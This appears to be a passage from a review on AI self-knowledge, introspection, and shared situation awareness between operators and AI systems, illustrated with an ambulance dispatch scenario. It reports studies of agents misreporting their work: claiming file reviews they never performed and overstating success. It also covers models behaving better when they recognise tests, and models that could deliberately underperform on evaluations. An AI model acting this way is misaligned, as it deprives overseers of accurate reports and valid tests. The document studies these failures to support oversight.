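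Kaddour and colleagues got better estimates by telling the reviewing model to look for bugs instead of asking whether the solution was correct. This cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The instruction lowered all of the GPT model's estimates by a similar amount, and recalibrating its original estimates would have reduced the error to 0.01. Claude's confidence fell more on the failed solutions, which suggests that it had found some real bugs, although the difference was not statistically significant.

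### Do agents report what they did?

Tracking progress should be the easiest part of self-awareness, since the agent's own records show what it has done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models file-review jobs, such as a security audit, and asked each agent to say how it had scoped the review. There were few enough files for each model to process them all together. The researchers then checked the log to see which files the agent had opened, leniently counting a file as covered if the agent had read a single line that appeared nowhere else.

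Agents missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 review runs. In 80% of those runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 read every file most often, in 47 of 100 runs, but in 39 of the other 53 it claimed to have read files that it hadn't opened. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that covered every file. One would expect agents that read less to miss more defects, but the false claim also removes the supervisor's reason to look again.

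Coding agents' reports on their everyday work are also unreliable. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports to software developers with the records of what the agents had done. They found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. In a separate set of cases, where users had challenged a claim and the agent had conceded, the most common fault was overstating success. Sorting out each problem took the user another 4.3 messages on average.

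Smyth and colleagues suggest that these failures may occur because training rewards agents for appearing to succeed. Poor introspection isn't needed to explain them, since an agent can find out which files it opened by reading its log, and an ordinary program can count them. If training is the cause, giving agents better access to their own state would not fix their reports.

### Can models observe their own internal states?

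Introspection would be more valuable for explaining things that logs don't record, such as why a system preferred vehicle 7. It is hard to test because a model can produce plausible descriptions of its inner workings by drawing on similar descriptions in its training data. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore tested whether models notice changes to their internal states. He recorded the pattern of internal activity associated with a word such as "dust", told a model that he might inject a thought into its activity, and asked whether it detected one. He added the pattern while the model answered.

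With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, the model's maker, called the ability "highly unreliable". He also cautioned that other details in the models' answers, such as what the injected thought felt like, may be invented.

What models report also depends heavily on how people train and prompt them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that suppressing the internal pattern that makes Gemma 3 27B refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0 to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues raised detection in a Qwen model from 0.3% to 39.9% by including a document in the prompt that argued that AI introspection is possible. A model that reports nothing unusual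 may therefore still hold information that it would report under different conditions.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that these experiments demonstrate introspection. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, and four openly available models often reported these as injections too. The models seemed able to notice something unusual but not to tell whether the cause was inside them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the wider evidence mixed. In one study it describes, models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

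An alarm that signals only that something is unusual could still be useful to an operator, whether or not it counts as introspection. But detecting a concept that a researcher has inserted is very different from correctly reporting the reason for an ordinary decision, which none of these experiments tested in normal use.

### When a model recognises a test

AI-safety researchers use "situational awareness" to mean that a model knows it is a model and knows whether it is being tested or in real use. This is separate from awareness of its own limits. A dispatch system could track its own errors perfectly without this knowledge, and a model that recognises tests may still judge its own abilities poorly.

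Several studies have found that models can tell test prompts from real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could separate the two in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the information was present in the models, but not that they used it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that models may recognise many of the prompts in existing tests of deception, and notes that asking a model whether it is being tested can reveal that it is. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models sometimes recognised tests of covert behaviour as tests, and misbehaved less when they did.

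Tests give an overseer weaker evidence when the system can recognise them. Suppose that an ambulance service stages 100 calls to test whether its dispatch system flatters the operator into accepting weak proposals. The system recognises 60 of the calls as staged and behaves well on all of them, but it flatters the operator on 10 of the other 40. The test shows a rate of 10%, but the rate on real calls would be about 25%, because the system has no reason to think those are tests. The service could reduce the problem by making staged calls harder to distinguish from real ones and by checking samples of real work. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

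Better knowledge of its own abilities could also help a model mislead its overseers. Barkan and colleagues note that a model trying to score below its true ability on a test has to know which questions it could answer. An overconfident model would misjudge this and score lower than it intended, which makes the deception easier to spot. They add that calibration could improve rapidly in future models. If it did, the deception would be harder to spot.

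### Self-knowledge that an overseer can check

An AI system's self-knowledge is most useful to an overseer when she can check it. She can compare confidence scores with results, recalibrate them, and use them to decide which cases to review first. Predictions that the system makes before starting a task can help her choose what to delegate, once she has corrected them in the same way. A model's general rating of its own skills is less useful, since *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings of themselves from a task description predicted their success poorly.

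For progress and faults, she should rely more on records than on the agent's account. Yang and colleagues built a checker that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the agent's records. It scored 93 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed problems and false alarms. The same model scored about 80 when given only a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims. The researchers based the checker's instructions on a study of similar reports, so it might do less well on other kinds of work.

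A second AI opinion is a weaker check if it relies on the same impressions as the first. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict whether attempts at programming tasks would succeed. Before the tasks began, the models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models looked for bugs in the finished solutions, they agreed in only 44% of cases, and 38% of those shared predictions were right.

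Introspective reports are the hardest to check, so an overseer should treat them as leads to investigate. If the dispatch system reports that it may be relying too much on callers' accents, the service can test this by rerunning the call with the same words in a different accent.

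## What do people and AI systems need to share, and how is it kept aligned?

An operator and her AI system can get in each other's way even when she understands the system well and it tracks its own limits accurately. Suppose that at 21:50 the ambulance operator decides to keep vehicle 2 near the stadium because a match ends at 22:00. She radios the crew, but the dispatch system's records still list the vehicle as free, so at 21:52 the system sends it to a sprained ankle on the other side of the city. Her plan was sensible, as was the system's choice given its records, but they lacked a shared picture of vehicle 2. Researchers disagree about how much of their picture of a situation teammates need to share.

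### How much has to match?

Endsley and Jones, who defined shared situation awareness, require the same understanding of the situation only where tasks overlap. A designer can find the overlap with a goal-directed task analysis for both the operator and the system. Suppose the analysis lists 40 things the operator needs to know and 60 the system needs, and that 15 are on both lists, such as which vehicles are free, which hospitals are taking stroke patients and who assigns the next call. The operator and the system should agree on those 15. Vehicle 2's status is one of them, so a button that lets the operator mark the vehicle as held would fix the problem.

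Two teammates can agree on a fact and still use it differently. In an example from the National Academies, weather matters to an air operations role because it delays flights, and to an army role because it affects troops and supply vehicles. Likewise, in heavy rain the dispatch system has to allow for slower journeys, and the operator for more road accidents. The National Academies suggest displays that let each person see what a fact means for a teammate's job, and turn that view off when it isn't useful.

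The overlap also changes when responsibilities move. If the system handles silent calls at night, the operator can ignore the details of each one, but she needs them as soon as she takes those calls back. The National Academies point out that who does what used to be fairly stable, so it was part of people's mental models. When people and AI systems pass tasks back and forth, who does what becomes part of the situation, and they have to keep track of it. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) accordingly extends the standard model of team awareness to cover clear roles and the freedom to exchange them.

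Stanton and colleagues, whose account is the main rival to this approach, analyse the whole control room instead of its individual members. In their account of distributed situation awareness, the knowledge needed to run the service is spread across people, screens and software. Each member has a different picture of the situation because each has a different job. These pictures have to be compatible, and information has to pass between members when someone needs it. For example, the system can store the exact positions of 30 vehicles while the operator remembers which crew sounded exhausted. She only needs to know that the system has the positions and how to look them up.

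Research on human teams gives this view some support. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) reviews work showing that teams rely on specialised expertise and on knowing who knows what, and that members don't all need the same knowledge.

But it is hard to tell whether two pictures are compatible until something goes wrong. A practical test is whether either party's next action would upset the other's plan. By that test, the operator's picture and the system's were incompatible from 21:50, although neither looked wrong on its own. Information can also be available in the control room without helping anyone. Lindley and colleagues followed a small scientific team that kept its slides, notes and data definitions in a repository shared by people and agents. Members didn't always check it for updates, it didn't highlight changes, and the agents didn't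 reliably bring up earlier material when it became relevant.

The idea of common ground comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark's work on conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, define it as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. For information to be mutual, it isn't enough for each person to have it, because people who act together rely on the information they think they share, as Clark explains in *Common ground*. If the operator marks vehicle 2 as held but sees no sign that the system has registered this, she may keep radioing the crew to check.

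Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, applied Clark's idea to teams. They list what members most need to know about one another:

- their roles and functions
- the routines the team can carry out
- their skills
- their goals, including how committed they are to the joint task
- their current condition, such as fatigue, time pressure and competing priorities

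According to this list, the operator has to know that the system will assign any free vehicle without asking her, and the system needs a record that she is saving vehicles for the end of the match.

Klein and colleagues add that joint activity depends on the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to keep coordinating and to tell the others before dropping out. In one of their examples, Bob drives behind Alice on the way home from a party because he doesn't know the route. If a friend made the arrangement and Bob isn't sure that Alice agreed to it, he may decide she is lost when she turns down several side streets, and drive off, leaving her to circle back and look for him. A dispatch system can't enter into such an agreement, but its designers can program it to alert the operator before it stops assigning calls.

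Common ground is harder to study than shared awareness, which researchers can test with freeze probes. *Reconsidering Common Ground* reports difficulties in using Clark's theory to analyse a recording of an abdominal operation. The National Academies note that some researchers have found the methods for studying common ground hard to apply and lacking in measures.

A designer can combine the three views. The overlap analysis identifies the facts that both the operator and the system need. The distributed view is a reason not to burden either of them with other facts, and common ground explains how they stay in agreement during a shift. Theorists would still disagree about whether a control room as a whole can be aware of something, but a designer can decide whether the screen needs a button for holding vehicles without settling that question.

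### What an AI system's situation model has to contain

An AI system can share a situation model with its operator only if it maintains one of its own. The National Academies argue that capable AI systems will need models that combine many objects, conditions and states, because labelling inputs one at a time isn't enough to understand a situation.

Suppose three people ring about the same crash from different sides of a roundabout, and the dispatch system correctly labels each call urgent. If it acts on the labels alone, it sends three vehicles to one crash and leaves the north without cover. To avoid this, it has to represent the three calls as reports of one crash. Uber's software in Tempe had a related weakness, since it stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

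The table sets out what the dispatch system's situation model would need.

| Part of the model | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and their states | One crash, three callers, vehicle 5 four minutes away | Three vehicles go to one crash |
| Goals and roles | Keep every area covered. Only the operator can release a held vehicle | The system sends vehicle 2 away from the stadium |
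| Causes | The match ends, traffic fills the bridge, and journeys north slow down | It plans for 22:00 with journey times from 21:00 |
| Uncertainty | Probably two people injured, possibly four | It sends one vehicle without keeping a second one close |
| Missing data | No position for vehicle 7 since 21:44 | It treats vehicle 7 as parked |

An AI system needs to know what causes what, as well as which events tend to occur together. Past records might show that traffic slows whenever police cars gather at the stadium. A system that has learned only this pattern will expect slow traffic when the police hold a training exercise there, and normal traffic on a match night when they park somewhere else. It would do better with a model in which the crowd causes both the slow traffic and the police presence. It also needs to know causes to compare actions that nobody has taken yet, for example by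 predicting what would happen to cover in the centre if vehicle 2 left now.

The priorities in the model also have to change. On an ordinary night, the system might try to reach each urgent call as fast as possible, but after a major accident the operator may want to keep some vehicles in reserve. If she switches to this goal and the system doesn't, they will choose different assignments even when they have the same facts.

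### What language-model agents keep instead

An agent built on a language model typically keeps its picture of the situation as text, in a plan, notes and files that it shares with people or other agents. Lindley and colleagues mention goal files, specifications and decision logs. The agent loads some of this text into its context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time.

If an AI agent keeps its notes as text, a supervisor can read and correct them, but the notes don't update themselves when the situation changes. Suppose the agent that prepares next month's ambulance rota has a note that Station 4 needs two paramedics every night. If the station closes for repairs, the note will stay the same, and a reader won't be able to tell from its wording that it is out of date.

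Lindley's group at Microsoft Research ran into this problem themselves. From March to October 2026 they kept their goals, specifications and documents in a shared repository, together with 186 meeting transcripts. Their agents consulted the goals and specifications first, but these often stayed the same when the group changed its mind in meetings. Records of people's work with agents didn't enter the wider repository. The researchers also found it hard to tell what an agent had in its context.

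Adding more notes may not help. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues, which found that context files made agents more expensive to run and did not generally improve their success.

Lindley and colleagues suggest that people and agents need to know a record's status as well as its content, including whether it is current or historical, whether later work has upheld or replaced it, and whether people accept or oppose it. The rota agent's note could record that the duty manager set the minimum on 3 October and that it applies only while the station is open. An agent could then check whether the station is open before relying on the note.

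Lindley and colleagues warn against treating a status such as "verified" or "current" as an objective label. A statistician may consider a result verified when a biologist doesn't, and a goal that was current when one agent used it may be out of date for the next. Their proposal is based on two small studies of teams and their own experience, and they haven't yet tested it on new projects.

### Keeping the pictures aligned

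The work on common ground and shared awareness suggests a procedure that the ambulance service could build into its control room:

1. **State goals and roles.** At the start of the shift, the operator confirms what the system should aim for, which calls it assigns without asking and which vehicles only she can release.
2. **Publish the current picture.** The screen shows the items that both need, such as free and held vehicles and the next planned assignments. The operator enters what the system can't detect.
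3. **Detect a mismatch.** The system compares its records with what is happening. At 21:51 its records have vehicle 2 returning to its station, but the vehicle has parked by the stadium.
4. **Repair it.** The system asks whether vehicle 2 is staying there. The operator answers that it is, until 22:30.
5. **Confirm.** The screen shows vehicle 2 as held until 22:30, and the next planned assignment now uses vehicle 3.

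Stating goals takes care because people can use the same word for different things. For example, one person might count a crew on its meal break as "free" while another might not. In Lindley's study, the scientific team had an agent ask them structured questions one at a time before the agent wrote any analysis. Three team members gave three different answers to one of the questions, a disagreement they might otherwise have discovered only in the results.

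The second step fails if the important decisions happen elsewhere. The same team settled many questions by talking around one screen, but not all of that discussion reached the agent's files. Similarly, the ambulance operator told the crew about vehicle 2 by radio but didn't tell the system.

For the third step, the service could add a teammate model like those discussed earlier, but simple comparisons will catch many mismatches. For example, a program can detect that a vehicle is away from its planned position without estimating what the operator knows.

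Designers can't rely on a language model to take these steps unprompted. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues in which language models did less than people to check for mutual understanding, and seemed to respond as if it already existed. People aren't reliable either, since other research that Lindley and colleagues cite found that they give AI systems little feedback, and that it is often poor.

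Clark and Brennan divide each contribution to a conversation into a presentation, in which one person says something, and an acceptance, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. Until then, the speaker can't tell whether the listener missed the remark, noticed it but misheard it, heard it but misunderstood it, or understood it, because the listener could be silent in any of these cases.

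Evidence that someone has understood a message varies in strength. In calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. Repetition is a good check on a number, because only the digits matter, but a weaker check on a plan. If the ambulance operator clicks "acknowledge" on a message that vehicle 2 is leaving, she may have noticed only that a message arrived. If she then sends vehicle 3 to the stadium, she has almost certainly understood it. Clark and Brennan count a relevant next action like this as positive evidence of understanding, and it takes no extra time.

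Confirming every change would take too long. If each of the 15 shared items changed ten times an hour and each confirmation took five seconds, the operator would spend 12.5 minutes of every hour confirming changes. If only 12 of the 150 changes affected a planned assignment, confirming those would take one minute. Clark and Brennan argue that people in conversation similarly look for enough evidence of understanding for their current purpose and try to keep their combined effort low.

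The easiest way to confirm something also depends on the medium. On the radio, a crew can say "okay" at the right moment, but nobody can look back at what they said unless there is a recording. A written message from the rota agent can be reread, but the agent gets no signal of whether or when the supervisor reads it. The agent therefore needs an explicit answer before it does anything that is hard to undo.

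### When the agent's plan keeps changing

Theories of team awareness usually assume that repeated updates bring team members' understanding of a situation closer together. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that when the team includes AI agents, updates can push it further apart. The paper is a commentary without new data, so this is a hypothesis, but the mechanism is plausible.

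In their account, the agent may revise its plan faster than a person can follow, and its early choices limit the later ones. The person judges each new version against the last, and the agent adjusts to her response, so both may build on the same early mistake.

Suppose the supervisor wants no paramedic to work more than six nights a month. The rota agent's first draft meets this limit but leaves four shifts unfilled. In each of the next four versions, the agent fills one gap by giving the same paramedic another night. The supervisor sees one small change each time and approves it. After four rounds of apparent agreement, the paramedic has ten nights. The updating would have worked if the supervisor or a program had compared each version with the original limit instead of the previous version.

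Human teams drift out of alignment in a similar way. Lindley and colleagues studied a machine-learning research team whose members sometimes believed they were pursuing the same objective but understood its priorities differently, and often found out only at the next meeting. Agents made this worse by increasing the team's output, so each person understood a smaller share of it.

Lou and colleagues propose comparing what each side expects to happen and how each ranks competing goals, because two parties can agree on the facts and still expect different things. They call agreement on these points projection congruence. For example, the supervisor and the rota agent may both have the information that August is short-staffed, but she expects it to ask her about overtime, while its next step is to cancel leave.

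A simple way to measure the match is to take the smaller of the two sides' probabilities for each possible outcome and add these up. In the earlier example, 14 of the 20 copies of the rota agent (70%) cancelled leave and 6 (30%) asked the supervisor first. If she had put the chance of a cancellation at 20% and the chance of being asked first at 80%, the match would be 20% + 30% = 50%.

| | Cancel leave | Ask the supervisor |
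|---|---|---|
| What copies of the agent do | 70% | 30% |
| What the supervisor expects | 20% | 80% |
| Smaller figure | 20% | 30% |

The overlap is 50%, where 100% would mean identical expectations. The figure doesn't show whether she or the agent should change. If she doesn't want cancellations, the service should change the agent's instructions, not just teach her to expect cancellations.

Since an agent's plan can change at any time, agreement at the start isn't enough. Lou and colleagues recommend that the agent get fresh authorisation before it goes beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly or passes work to other systems. Lindley and colleagues recommend that an agent check a record that may be out of date before relying on it, if a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. The rota agent should recheck the minimum staffing at Station 4 before it messages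 the crews, but it needn't before every edit to a private draft.

### Scoring agreement against accuracy

A service might test whether its operator and its AI system understand the situation the same way by asking both the same freeze-probe questions. Counting how often their answers agree would be misleading. Suppose the operator and the system each answer eight of ten yes-or-no questions correctly.

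| | Both miss the same two | They miss different ones |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 10 | 6 |
| Both right | 8 | 6 |
| At least one right | 8 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 0 |

Suppose a person and an AI system each answer eight of ten questions correctly. If both miss the same two, they agree on all ten and neither can correct the other. If they miss different ones, they agree on only six, but on every question at least one of them is right. A service that scored only agreement would rate the first team higher.

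The second team still has to work out which member is right about each of the four facts they disagree on. If it decided by tossing a coin, it would get two of the four right and eight right overall, on average, which is no better than either member alone. The disagreements are useful because the operator can see from them which four facts to check, for example by radioing a crew.

Perfect agreement can even be a warning sign. If the operator and the system each got two of the ten questions wrong at random, they would miss the same two only once in 45 times. Matching errors therefore probably have a common source, such as a stale position feed. An operator who learns everything from the system's screen will tend to repeat its errors, so a shared display can raise agreement without raising accuracy. This is a good reason to keep the radio as a separate source of information.

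When a question has more than two possible answers, both sides can also be wrong in different ways. In *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009) report that Jones and Endsley distinguished this from both sides being wrong in the same way, which they counted as shared but inaccurate awareness. Saner and colleagues argued that awareness is truly shared only if it is also accurate.

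They tested a measure based on this idea with 17 people in a military rescue exercise. In each of 15 freeze probes, participants said how many incidents were under way and answered questions about each one. For every pair of participants, the researchers compared the proportions of correct answers, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

similarity = 1 − |*p*₁ − *p*₂| / (*p*₁ + *p*₂)

If either person got nothing right, their similarity score was zero. A further adjustment lowered the score when people had reported too many or too few incidents, which reduced the average across the 136 possible pairs from 0.60 to 0.40. Scoring that ignored missed or imagined incidents could therefore make two people seem to share much more than they did.

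But the formula doesn't do what Saner and colleagues wanted, because it compares how much two people got right, not which answers they got right. If there are six incidents and each person correctly describes a different three, the formula gives 1 − 0/1, or perfect similarity. This probably helps explain why the pairs averaged 0.40 when the individuals averaged only 0.21 on the corrected scores. If sharing means having the same correct facts, a pair can't share more than its less informed member knows. Their other results need caution for the same reason, including the surprising finding that pairs outside the central coordinating team shared more awareness than pairs inside it.

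An ambulance service would do better to count the outcomes directly, as in the table. The service can get a conventional dispatch system's answers from that system's records. For a language-model agent, it should also check what the agent does next, because the agent's written answer may not match what it acts on. The agreement score should cover only the 15 items that both the person and the AI system need.

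## Does shared awareness lead to better joint decisions?

An ambulance service can score how well its operator and its dispatch system agree, but agreement is only worth having if it leads them to better decisions. The argument that it will is a chain of cause and effect:

1. The person and the AI system have the same accurate picture of the facts, goals and roles that concern them both.
2. They therefore divide the work more sensibly and help each other at the right time.
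3. The team gets better results.

Suppose the operator and the system both treat vehicle 2 as held at the stadium. The system sends vehicle 3 to the sprained ankle instead, so when a spectator collapses at 22:05, vehicle 2's crew arrives within a minute. According to the National Academies, a shared picture should help in this way because people who share mental models can anticipate what their teammates need.

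This reasoning comes from research on human teams. According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review, that research has linked better shared models to better performance, but it is unclear how such models form when some team members are AI agents, or how to measure them. Experiments with AI agents have mostly examined shared awareness and team results, and less whether the team divided its work better.

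### Experiments on teams with AI members

Two experiments used NeoCITIES, a simulation in which a team responds to emergencies by allocating scarce resources under time pressure. *Let's Think Together!* compared all-human teams of three with three-member teams that included one or two AI agents. Both kinds of team developed a common understanding gradually, and communication sped this up. Mixed teams benefited particularly from talking about actions and stating their goals explicitly. But people trusted their AI teammates less and felt that the team understood each other less, and the similarity of members' mental models was inconsistent. A 2026 review of 192 articles by Tremblay, de Hemptinne and colleagues also lists limited shared understanding among its findings. Shared understanding therefore seems harder to achieve with an AI teammate, but these findings don't settle whether it is worth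 the effort.

*Who/What Is My Teammate?* compared all-human, mixed and all-AI teams in the same simulation. The all-human teams had lower team situation awareness and lower scores than the mixed teams. This is consistent with team awareness improving performance, but it is only a correlation, like the link between individual awareness and performance. An AI teammate that takes in every incident report at once and allocates resources quickly could raise both awareness and the score, even if neither affected the other. People's ratings of how well their team understood each other did not predict performance, so a service can't identify its best teams by asking members for those ratings.

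To show that shared awareness causes better decisions, researchers have to vary it. In *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, Walsh (2023) studied pairs of one person and one AI system, varying how correct their models of the task were and how complete their models of each other were. Shared models made decisions faster and more accurate. Performance improved when the person and the system each had a model of the other, but when only one of them did, some aspects of performance improved and others got worse. An operator who understands the dispatch system may therefore gain less if the system has no information about what she can do.

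In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) object that the members of such pairs usually have the same information and the same job, so they have little to coordinate. In their experiment, each participant managed two AI agents after a simulated storm. One agent recommended where to deliver food and the other where to put a generator. The participant made the final choice on a map divided into 64 squares, using data on population, power cuts, flooding and no-go areas. Each agent was right half the time, and in some conditions the two agents processed the same flood and no-go data inconsistently. The researchers explained this inconsistency to only some participants.

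Participants who had the explanation made better choices as the experiment went on, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. They accepted more of the agents' suggestions, and when the agents conflicted, they judged more accurately how competent each one was. This experiment comes closer than the others to testing the whole chain from awareness to better decisions, because the researchers changed what people knew, the results improved, and better judgement of the agents is a plausible reason. But participants made only 12 decisions, all on a simple map, and learned about the agents from instructions, whereas an operator usually has to work out for herself that two sources are inconsistent.

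Better awareness doesn't always improve performance. In the Minecraft experiments by Paleja's group, the display that gave people the best awareness of the agent slowed experts down.

### Training people for the teamwork

A service can also train its staff to coordinate with an AI system, which acts directly on the middle of the chain. In *The Impact of Training on Human-Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (2021), 30 teams of three carried out missions that included photographing targets. One member of each team was a confederate of the researchers who played an autonomous agent. Some teams first practised coordination, some learned how far to trust the agent, and a control group had other training. The teams that had practised coordination photographed targets faster and overcame more of the agent's failures. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were on average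 ten teams per type of training, and a person playing an agent may fail in more understandable ways than a real one.

Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, studied people learning an unfamiliar logistics task and how to work with an AI partner at the same time. Some received early guidance on how to use the partner's help, while others learned at their own pace. Guidance made the teams much more robust, and guided teams tended to score higher. This is a reason to teach operators when a new dispatch system is useful, rather than leave them to find out by trial and error.

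Guidance of this kind may concern one system or AI agents in general. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) examines whether people can efficiently learn general skills for teamwork with AI agents. The difference matters when a system is updated. An operator's knowledge that version 4 misjudges strokes may be wrong for version 5, but a habit of entering into the system everything she tells a crew by radio would remain useful with any system.

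The National Academies found no universally accepted way to train human-AI teams. A common method for human teams is cross-training, in which members learn one another's jobs. The National Academies report that perturbation training, which disrupts a team's routine during practice so that members have to find new ways to coordinate, sometimes works better.

Both methods would need some adapting for the control room. For cross-training, the operator could spend an hour in the simulator assigning vehicles using only the data the system receives. She would quickly notice that the system has no information about which crews are exhausted. For perturbation training, the trainer could cut the position feed for ten minutes without warning and see whether the operator notices and takes over the calls that depend on it.

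### Do people and AI systems together beat either alone?

Better teamwork with an AI system doesn't guarantee that the team will outperform the system or the person working alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

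People working with AI systems scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from people working with AI would beat one from people alone about 67% of the time, and one from the better of the two about 44% of the time. The results varied a lot with the kind of task and with whether the person or the AI was better at it.

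| Experiments in the 2024 analysis | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended, such as a text or image | +0.19, which could be chance |
| AI system better than the person | −0.54 |
| Person better than the AI system | +0.46 |

In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI system's input. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how this arrangement can help or hurt. When participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI system alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the system 69%. When they identified birds in photographs, the system alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the system 90%.

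Accepting every answer from the system would have given a score of 73% on both tasks. With the hotel reviews, people changed more right answers to wrong ones than they corrected, a net loss of four answers per 100. With the birds, they corrected more than they got wrong by overruling the system, a net gain of 17 per 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system. The same reasoning applies to agent awareness. An operator who knows that the dispatch system misjudges strokes should correct its errors on more stroke calls and interfere less with its ratings of chest pain, which it handles well.

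Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a different explanation for creative tasks, where a person can supply the idea and leave the AI system to fill in the routine parts. In most decision tasks, the person and the system each do the whole job and then one overrides the other. Only three of the experiments gave them separate parts of the job in advance. The average gain in those three was 0.22, but with so little data the true effect could be a loss.

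None of this tests the chain, because the 2024 analysis did not include awareness among the factors it compared. The closest factors were whether the system gave explanations and whether it showed its confidence, and neither made a significant difference. Both are features of the display, and researchers can show people an explanation without measuring whether it improved their understanding of the system.

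### Has newer AI changed the result?

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only the studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason to think it was fading. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a loss again in a newer and almost entirely different set of experiments, all on generative AI. People and AI together beat people alone by an average of 0.53 across 1,955 results from 420 papers. They fell short of the better of the two by 0.35 in the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced this loss to 0.20.

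Combinations of a person and an AI system did better when the two handled different parts of the work, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the two did better alone. That supports the last step of the chain, from a better division of work to better results. The support is weak, because the researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, unlike in 2024. Again, awareness was not among the factors reported.

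AI agents did almost all the work for the 2026 analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the figures. A second AI system from a different developer checked random samples of 30 papers. It agreed with 90% of the decisions based on titles and abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and it found no errors in the extracted figures. The researchers' own checks were equally small. The second system would struggle to catch errors that both systems tend to make. However, people did the work for the 2024 analysis and got a similar result, so such errors are less likely to explain the overall pattern.

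Both analyses are also slightly biased against the combination, because the researchers used the scores to identify the better of the person and the AI system. When the two are about equally good, luck helps decide which scores higher, and the higher score will tend to overstate ability. This bias probably explains little of the combination's loss where the AI system was well ahead.

The analyses also leave out tasks that a person or an AI system can't do alone. Much control-room work is like this, since the operator can't track 30 vehicles by herself and the dispatch system can't detect from radio calls that a crew is exhausted. Where law or safety requires a person, the relevant comparison may be between the combination and people alone, and the combination usually did better.

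One reason to keep a person involved is that they may catch the AI system's errors on unusual cases. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues that tested this on three difficult tasks, using cases unlike those the system had learned from. People working with the system still did no better than the system alone.

### Keeping a second opinion

A second opinion helps a team only if it sometimes differs from the first. Fully shared awareness could therefore harm joint decisions by leading the operator and the system to make the same mistakes for the same reasons.

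Suppose that 100 callers are having strokes. The dispatch system recognises 80 of the strokes, and the operator would also recognise 80 without its help. The service sends a stroke crew if either the system or the operator flags a possible stroke.

| How the operator forms her view | System's 20 misses that she catches | Strokes that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, so that her errors have no connection with the system's | 16 | 4 |
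| After seeing "not a stroke", which talks her out of half of those 16 | 8 | 12 |
| From the same cues as the system, so that she misses the same calls | 0 | 20 |

Her ability is the same in all three cases, but her second opinion is worth much less when her judgement depends on the system's. Independence also leads to more false alarms. Suppose 900 other callers are not having strokes, and she and the system each wrongly suspect a stroke in 5% of them. The service would send about 88 unnecessary stroke crews if their errors were unrelated, compared with 45 if they made the same errors.

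Hiding the system's verdict from the control-room operator may not make her judgement independent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that people and AI systems may make correlated judgements because they rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. An operator who reads only the call-taker's notes, as the system does, may miss a stroke that the caller describes as feeling drunk. She is more likely to recognise it if she can hear the caller's slurred speech.

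Supporters of shared awareness can reply that a team needs to share goals, roles and the facts that both members act on, but not judgements. The operator and the system should both treat a missed stroke as worse than a wasted journey, and both should follow the same rule when they disagree. Each can assess a call without first seeing the other's assessment.

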